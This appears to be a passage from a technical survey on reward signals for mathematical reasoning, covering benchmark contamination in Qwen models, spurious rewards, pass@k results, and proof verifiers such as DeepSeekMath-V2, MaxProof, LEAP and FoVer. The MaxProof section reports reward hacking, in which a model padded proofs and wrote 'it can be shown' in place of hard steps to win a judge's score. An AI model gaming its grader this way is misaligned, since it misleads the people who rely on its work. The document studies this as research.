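Code use does not fully explain the gains. When solutions containing Python could no longer earn a reward, the format reward stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers raised MATH500 accuracy as much as before. Shao and colleagues suggest that training may also have reduced repetition. With correct rewards, unlike random ones, code use rose at first and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

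With random or wrong rewards, the accuracy of Llama and OLMo models nearly always stayed about the same or fell. But Qwen models aren't the only ones that can gain from such rewards. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Llama model improved with them on two kinds of logic problem, while almost never using code. How well the task fits what the model already tends to do may matter more than the model family.

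None of these experiments rewarded individual steps, but they show that a large gain on Qwen2.5-Math is weak evidence for any reward, including one from a PRM, unless it is compared with the gain from another reward. For this reason, PRIME's 3.3-point lead over answer checks is more informative than its 15.1-point headline gain. As a further control, randomly shuffling the step scores would show whether their accuracy matters or only their effect on the training algorithm.

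### Problems the model has already seen

One MATH500 problem begins "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power?", and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated this test on whole benchmarks. The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word when given the first 60% of the text.

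| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems. Comparing the two AIME years is especially useful because their format and difficulty are similar, but the 2025 problems appeared after the model was trained. These results are strong evidence that many older benchmark problems were in the Qwen2.5 models' training data.

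Newer and larger models show the same pattern. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 80% of each problem. Qwen3-14B-Base answered 58.2% of the truncated MATH500 problems correctly and Qwen2.5-32B answered 60.0%, while a Llama model answered 2.8%. On AIME 2025, the two Qwen models scored 0% and 3.3%. AIME problems are harder, so memorization doesn't explain the whole difference between the two tests. But Qwen's large lead over Llama on the same truncated MATH500 problems can't be explained by difficulty. On a factual quiz outside mathematics, Qwen models had no consistent advantage at completing the text.

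To remove memory from the experiment, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems called RandomCalculation. Each combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in one to 20 operations. An exact match with a long decimal is rare, so the correct reward gave partial credit:

*r* = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* the true one. An answer of 50.4 when the true value is 50 earns about 0.80.

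The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for five-step and ten-step calculations. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains on five-step problems, and these gains mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. When the team reversed the reward so that better answers earned less, performance collapsed.

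Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help Qwen recall memorized answers. They accept that clipping strengthens what the model already favours, but they think this is mostly memory, whereas Shao and colleagues emphasize a way of reasoning, which is to write code that the model can't run. The arithmetic test can't fully settle which explanation is right. Writing such code helps little with ten operations on long decimals, so random rewards might fail there under either explanation. The correct reward also gave partial credit, while the random one was a coin toss.

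Other evidence supports a mixture of the two explanations. Random, wrong and format rewards changed accuracy on AIME 2025 by −0.4 to 4.5 points, much less than on the 2024 problems, as the memory explanation predicts. But Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which recalling a fixed answer can't explain. The model stopped using code when they reworded the story around the numbers, so it may have memorized types of problem along with ways to solve them.

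Later studies also disagree. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training problems that are probably new to Qwen2.5-Math, but the test problems may still have leaked. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memory shortcuts inside the model. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of its conclusion.

Prompt format also complicates these tests. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH500 with the official chat format than without it. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy the model already had without the format.

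The leaks could affect PRM results as well. A verifier that starts from a Qwen mathematics model may identify the right answer to a MATH500 problem without checking any steps. This could explain some of the large gain with Mistral in Jia and colleagues' comparison, where the verifier started from a model in the affected family. Their comparison used only MATH500, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from leaks.

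### How much room GSM8K and MATH leave

Even without leaks, GSM8K and MATH leave a verifier little room to improve on strong models. Math-Shepherd's PRM reached 93.3% on GSM8K, and DeepSeek-R1's 97.3% on MATH500 left about 14 problems unsolved. Tu and colleagues measured 92.0% on MATH for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 are almost certainly close to the maximum score on both tests, so a two-point gain from a verifier would be most of the improvement still possible.

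Published scores on harder tests can be difficult to reproduce. Tu and colleagues reran published models on AIME 2024 with the same prompts and answer checker, averaging accuracy over 32 answers per problem. Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9% instead of the reported 46.7%, Polaris-7B scored 66.5% instead of 72.6%, and DAPO-Qwen-32B scored 51.6% instead of 50.0%. Some of these differences are larger than the gains that PRM studies attribute to step rewards.

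### New ability or greater reliability?

Leaked test problems and prompt formats don't explain all of the gains from reinforcement learning, since training with correct rewards also improves results on new problems. Researchers still disagree about whether the models gain new abilities or use existing ones better. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with answer-based rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32B base model was about nine points ahead with 128 attempts per problem (pass@128).

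Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 20% to 80% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 40%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

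In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised accuracy at every number of attempts. This fits DeepSeek's finding that smaller models learned more from DeepSeek-R1's solutions than from their own reinforcement learning.

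A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the answer, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind the base model's right answers to GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. At least one solution had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and for five out of six of the hardest AIME problems. The samples are small, and the problems may have leaked into the training data, which would help the base model because a memorized solution needs to appear only once. But the team saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess rarely passes all the tests.

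Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. CoT-Pass@K counts a problem as solved only if at least one of *K* solutions has both a right answer and correct reasoning. By this measure, a 32B model trained with answer-based rewards beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

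Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that answer rewards favour correct reasoning. Let *p* be the share of solutions with correct reasoning, and let *α* and *β* be the chances that correct and flawed reasoning lead to the right answer. With a large group of samples, GRPO's average credit is

(1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*)/*σ* for correct reasoning, and −*p*(*α* − *β*)/*σ* for flawed reasoning

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *p* is 0.3, *α* 0.9 and *β* 0.2, the credits are 1.00 and −0.43. Answer rewards therefore provide some process supervision indirectly. But if flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 80% of the time, the credit for correct reasoning falls to 0.19. Step rewards should have the most to add in such cases, though only if the PRM can find the flaws.

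The experimental result depends on an 8B judge, a version of Qwen3 trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The team checked the judge's reliability by hand, but it could still favor the long, explicit solutions that reinforcement learning encourages, or reject valid solutions that skip steps. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found more correct reasoning in the base model than this reply to their work suggests.

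A larger study supports the view that most of the gain is in reliability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 released models trained on final answers with the models they started from. It divides each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing (reliability), and solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong. The last part subtracts the problems that only the starting model solved. On physics problems, with each model held to its training length limit, the average gain was 4.6 points, of which 1.7 came from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from newly solved problems.

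Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on each of the four physics and mathematics sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. The starting models could already reason at length, often because they had learned from a stronger model, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

In PRM studies, a step reward that merely shortens solutions could also raise accuracy under a tight token limit, because more solutions would finish, without improving the reasoning. Yang recommends comparing models under a token limit at least as high as the one used in training.

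Whether reinforcement learning gives a model new ability depends partly on how ability is defined. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but replaced its top-choice token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Just starting each of the base model's solutions with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

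The base model could evidently write nearly all of a good solution, but it didn't make the few decisions that mattered. When the team used the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement, accuracy was only 14.7%. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so taking only a few decisions from the trained model kept more of the base model's variety. If so few decisions matter, rewarding individual steps could in principle be more efficient than giving every token the same credit. The experiment didn't test whether a PRM can identify these decisions.

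Some kinds of training do seem to extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gave a little help on problems at the edge of the model's ability, so that some attempts succeeded and could be rewarded. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training, though part of the new ability presumably came from the teacher. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that reinforcement learning mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability. Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the much longer training runs of the leading laboratories.

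Training that makes each answer more reliable but the set of answers less varied can lower pass@N, so a verifier can improve accuracy less by choosing among them. A PRM may therefore look more useful when tested on a base model's varied solutions than it would after reinforcement learning.

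## Checking proofs: DeepSeekMath-V2, MaxProof and Lean

Nearly all the methods so far were tested on problems with a final answer that a program can check. But a proof problem states the conclusion in advance, so every attempt ends with the same line, whether or not the argument works. Rollout labels are useless here because a completer can always reach that conclusion by asserting the hard part. Majority voting also fails, because there are no different answers to count.

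*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false claim can invalidate a whole proof even if every later step follows correctly from it.

Researchers have two main replacements for the answer key. One is a language model that checks the proof for faults. The other is a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every inference in a proof written in its formal language.

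### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier and a check on the verifier

One simple method has a judge mark each step of a proof and accept the proof only if every step passes. In *LemmaBench* (2026), a judge used this way tended to reject proofs over imprecisions that people would consider insignificant.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, instead trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and give the whole proof one score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. The team, at DeepSeek, collected 17,503 competition problems, had a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. In reinforcement learning, a correctly formatted response from the verifier earned

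1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score gets the full reward even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. To fix this, the team also had experts grade the verifier's written analyses, and used those grades to train a meta-verifier that checks whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The true gain may be smaller, because the verifier had been trained to increase that same measure.

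The verifier then provided the reward for a proof generator, which also had to assess its own work:

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-analysis

If the verifier scores a proof 0 but the generator rates it 1, the generator's reward is 0. If the generator also rates the proof 0 and accurately explains why it fails, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives a reward of 1.

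As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the human graders with more verification:

1. The verifier analyses each proof *n* times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault *m* times, and the analysis stands if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault stands, it gets 1. The team discards the remaining proofs.

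This procedure relies on searching for faults repeatedly and on faults being easier to confirm than to find. If a single analysis detects a flaw 10% of the time, at least one of 64 independent analyses will detect it 99.9% of the time. But as with ScalePRM's votes, more checks don't help with a flaw that the model can't recognise. The flawed proof then gets a 1, and the next verifier is trained on that label. The team reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, but gives no agreement rate.

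The verifier checks the steps, but the generator receives one reward for the whole proof, so the training is not process supervision in the strict sense.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), worth 35 of 42 points. It scored 73.8% on China's 2024 national olympiad and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs.

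All three results relied on extensive search. The model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and analysed each one 64 times. It then paired the 64 best proofs with eight analyses each to produce 512 revised proofs, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. The paper gives no contest scores for single attempts, but on 91 easier problems, single attempts by DeepSeekMath-V2 beat those by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every field. However, DeepSeek's own verifier graded these attempts, and only DeepSeek's generator had been trained to score well on it.

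### MaxProof: keeping false positives low

The Chinese company MiniMax concluded that its own models couldn't yet verify proofs reliably enough to provide a reward. In its blog post *MaxProof*, the company explains that it used outside frontier models as judges instead.

An earlier training run with a single judge had ended in reward hacking. The share of proofs that scored high in training but low with an independent judge rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. The proofs nearly tripled in length, and phrases such as "it can be shown" replaced the hard parts. The accompanying paper, *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports that of 30 proofs with perfect training scores, the independent judge rated 17% correct, 50% partially correct and 33% incorrect.

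One of these cases shows that the independent judge was unreliable too. In a problem from the 2010 IMO, the task is to determine whether certain moves can turn six boxes with one coin each into five empty boxes and one with exactly 2010^(2010^2010) coins. The model correctly answered yes but gave no real argument, so the judge's score of 0.05 was reasonable. But the judge's explanation was wrong. It said that the answer is no because 2⁵ leaves a remainder of −1 when divided by 2011, but 2⁵ is 32. Chen and colleagues repeat the judge's error in their discussion. DeepSeek's meta-verifier should catch this kind of mistake, where the score is fair but the reason given for it is invented.

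For its next model, M3, MiniMax built a more cautious verifier. Fixed rules give a score of zero to empty, repetitive or overlong proofs. A model then rewrites each remaining proof in a standard style, so that stock headings and phrases can't influence the score. Three judges score the rewritten proof, two with a grading scheme based on a human solution and one without, and the lowest score becomes the reward for the whole proof. The team did not use step rewards because it expected step labels to be noisy.

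If three judges each independently approved 20% of flawed proofs and 90% of correct ones, all three would approve only 0.8% of flawed proofs, but also only 73% of correct ones. Chen and colleagues accept the loss of correct proofs because wrongly approving a proof teaches the model to repeat the error, while wrongly rejecting one usually just loses a training example. Real judges make some of the same mistakes, so false positives will fall by less than in this calculation.

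MiniMax trained separate versions of M3 to write proofs, find errors and repair proofs, then merged them into one model. The error finder learned to reproduce the outside judges' verdicts and the faults they listed, so its standard of correctness came from stronger models. At test time, the merged model does all the work:

1. It writes 32 proofs and checks each four times, keeping the lowest score.
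2. It picks four promising proofs and writes two new versions of each, one that repairs the reported errors and one that tries a different route.
3. It repeats step 2 for up to ten rounds, or until two proofs have full marks.
4. It compares the four best proofs in pairs, with three votes per pair, until one is left.

The table compares results with and without this search. USAMO is the American national olympiad, and both contests are scored out of 42.

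| Method | IMO 2025 | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 27 | 26 |
| Best of the 32 initial proofs | 24 | 36 |
| Final choice after the search | 35 | 36 |
| Best proof found during the search | 35 | 40 |

The search added eight points on the IMO and ten on the USAMO. The second row sums the best initial score for each problem. Its IMO total is lower than the score for one attempt, so the two figures must come from different samples or different grading.

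On the USAMO, the best initial proofs were worth 36 points in total. For one problem, the search later improved the best proof from two points to six, but the final comparison picked a two-point proof. By these figures, the gain on the USAMO came from sampling and selection, and the repairs added nothing to the final score. But the paper's notes contradict its table on one other USAMO problem, so the repairs may have helped there. On the IMO, repairs raised the best available total from 24 to 35. Experts reviewed the final proofs and confirmed that all those with full marks were correct.

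A stronger base model could reduce the need for search. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, GPT-5.5 scored 90.9 without search and M3 scored 67.4.

### When all the judges agree

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides better data on strict verification. It describes Nvidia's system for the 2026 IMO, which used two versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra as verifiers. Each version judged a proof eight times, and the system accepted the proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. The team also tested looser rules on 300 proofs, using the verdicts of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as the standard.

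| Full-mark judgements required | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The team selected difficult cases for this test, so the rates don't apply to proofs in general. Requiring unanimity almost eliminated false acceptances but rejected four out of five correct proofs. These rejections are tolerable in a search because the rejected proofs stay in the pool, where the system can still refine them or submit them at the end.

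The panel unanimously accepted 25 proofs. The jury gave full marks to 23 of them and six out of seven to another. The remaining proof, whose conclusion has a counterexample, got zero. Three versions of Nemotron had each judged that proof eight times and given it full marks every time, so no voting rule could have caught the error.

At the contest, official graders gave full marks to all four proofs the panel had accepted and one point each to the other two, for a total of 30. The system's own verifiers had estimated about 32, and the outside jury reached about the same total when it graded the proofs later. The extra points came from the two unsolved problems, so models from four companies overrated the same proofs.

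Frontier models also missed critical errors in the university- and doctoral-level proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026). A model's skill at writing proofs did not reliably predict its skill at checking them, which fits the earlier results for Qwen's mathematical and general models on ProcessBench.

### Formal proofs with LEAP

Lean can check whether a proof is valid without a judge. A Lean proof is similar to a computer program, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each inference follows from fixed rules. The result therefore doesn't depend on how strong the model is or how persuasively it writes. Lean can also be used to choose among samples, because if one of 128 attempts is a valid proof, Lean identifies it. Best-of-N accuracy therefore equals pass@N.

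*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 60 olympiad-style problems, half basic and half advanced, whose statements Lean experts had formalised by hand. With 128 attempts per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20.0% of the basic problems and 3.3% of the advanced ones. Both figures stayed the same when the model was given a correct informal proof to translate into Lean. The team concludes that the main obstacle was writing valid Lean code, not the mathematics.

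LEAP is a framework that lets a general model work on a formal proof in stages:

1. The model writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and uses the error messages to revise it.
2. If this fails, the model proposes intermediate results, called lemmas, and writes a Lean proof of the theorem that takes them for granted. Lean permits this through a placeholder, "sorry", which stands for a missing proof.
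3. Lean checks that the theorem really follows from the lemmas.
4. A language model reviews whether the lemmas are relevant and easier to prove than the theorem.
5. If they are, the system tries to prove each lemma in the same way. It stores the lemmas so that other attempts can reuse them.

The review is necessary because Lean checks whether a plan is valid, not whether it makes progress. In one run without the review, the model reduced a theorem to a lemma that restated the theorem. On the Putnam problem that took LEAP the longest, LEAP succeeded within two runs with the reviewer and failed in all eight runs without it. A bad review can waste computation, but it can't make Lean accept an invalid proof.

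LEAP solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam with two runs per problem, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none in 128 direct attempts at each. The next table gives the results on the olympiad-style problems. Numina-Lean-Agent is a rival framework, and Goedel-Prover is a smaller model trained specifically for Lean.

| Method | Base model | Basic problems | Advanced problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 direct attempts | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 10.0% | 0% |
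| 128 direct attempts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, two runs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, two runs | Claude Opus 4.5, advised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| LEAP, two runs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% |

The framework makes a large difference, since scores vary widely across the three rows where Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main model. The base model also matters. Numina-Lean-Agent scored 33 points higher on the basic problems and 20 points higher on the advanced ones when Claude Opus 4.5 was the main model.

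Feedback from Lean also helps only if the model can use it. Gemini solved 20.0% of the basic problems with 128 separate attempts at each, and 36.6% with one attempt that it revised up to 20 times. The same change lowered Goedel-Prover's score from 10.0% to 6.6%.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement it receives. It can't tell whether that statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem about continuous functions: on a compact set *K*, such a function attains its maximum. A correct formal version assumes that *K* is not empty and claims:

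there is an *x* in *K* such that, for every *y* in *K*, *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*)

Reversing the order gives a different claim:

for every *y* in *K*, there is an *x* in *K* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*)

This version is trivially true, because *x* can be *y*. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it, although it doesn't establish that a maximum exists. Another faulty version is false because it leaves out the condition that *K* is not empty. It would probably lead to a long search for a proof that doesn't exist.

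*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes cruder failures, in which Lean files compiled even though they were empty, defined a concept as "True", or contained only one direction of a two-way theorem. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) therefore treats compiling and faithfulness as separate requirements in its test of 227 textbook statements.

Human experts wrote the formal statements for LEAP's main tests. When a model translates the statements, the translation still needs checking, often by another model. *AIProver* (2026) prompts a model to match each clause of the English theorem to a part of the Lean statement, then look for anything that the English doesn't require. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses Lean to check individual steps of informal proofs, and a model scores how faithfully each formal statement represents its step. This brings Lean closer to being a general source of step labels, but the labels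 again depend on a model's judgment. If the translation corrects an error, Lean will accept a step that is wrong in the original.

### Formal step labels for training a PRM

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the translation problem by labelling solutions that are formal from the start. Its method, FoVer, uses Z3 (an automated logic solver) and Isabelle (a proof assistant similar to Lean).

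In one example, the premises are "*A* implies *B*", "*B* implies *C*" and "*A*", and the goal is to derive *C*. A model writes two steps:

1. *A* implies *B*, and *A* is true, so *B* is true.
2. *B* is true, and *A* implies *B*, so *C* is true.

For each step, Z3 searches for a case in which the stated reasons are true and the conclusion is false. No such case exists for step 1, so the step is correct. Step 2 is wrong because its stated reasons still hold when *A* and *B* are true and *C* is false. *C* follows from the original premises, but not from the reasons given. A rollout label would probably miss this error, because the solution reaches the right conclusion.

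The team labelled 40,000 steps, half of them wrong, from logic problems and formal versions of grade-school mathematics. They then trained PRMs from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and tested them on informal solutions. On ProcessBench, they measured how often a PRM scores a correct step above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. Training raised this from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. This is good evidence that training on formal steps helps a model check informal ones. These figures aren't comparable with F1 scores.

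The gains in selecting answers were again small. Compared with using the same model as a PRM without the training, average best-of-7 accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% with Qwen. The main results don't include majority voting, so they don't show whether the PRMs beat it. With Qwen 3 4B, a newer model, the average gain over five reasoning tests was only 0.7 points, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.2% to 91.6%.

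Formal training may also make a PRM too strict. The Llama PRM's score for one step in a solution fell from 1.00 to 0.68 after training, apparently because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, although the rounding didn't affect the answer.

### People, base models and remaining errors

| | DeepSeekMath-V2 | MaxProof | LEAP | FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | DeepSeek-V3.2 at first, then the trained generator | MiniMax-M3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B |
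| Completer | None | None | None | None |
| Judge | The trained verifier and meta-verifier | Outside frontier models in training, M3 in the search | Lean for proofs; a language model for plans | Z3 and Isabelle |
| Starting weights of the verifier | A fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3.2 | M3's base model | No trained verifier | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Work by people | Scores for proofs and for analyses | Reference solutions and example grading schemes | Formal statements | Problems from existing datasets; no step labels |
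| Errors that can get through | Faults that the verifier never recognises | Faults that all the judges miss | A formal statement that means something else | Few in the formal labels; the PRM's own mistakes on informal text |

All four methods depend on a capable base model, but the problems a weak one causes depend on how the proofs are checked. When a model is the judge, a weak one produces wrong labels, and training can then spread the errors. With Lean, a weak generator produces fewer proofs. FoVer can get accurate labels even from small models, since it needs both right and wrong steps, but those labels cover only problems that the solver or proof assistant can handle.

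Difficult informal proofs are therefore still hard to check without a strong judge. Agreement between judges is useful evidence that a proof is correct, but the refuted proof with 24 perfect judgements shows that even unanimous judgements can be wrong. With Lean, people have much less to check, because a reader who trusts the kernel needs to check only the theorem statement and its definitions.
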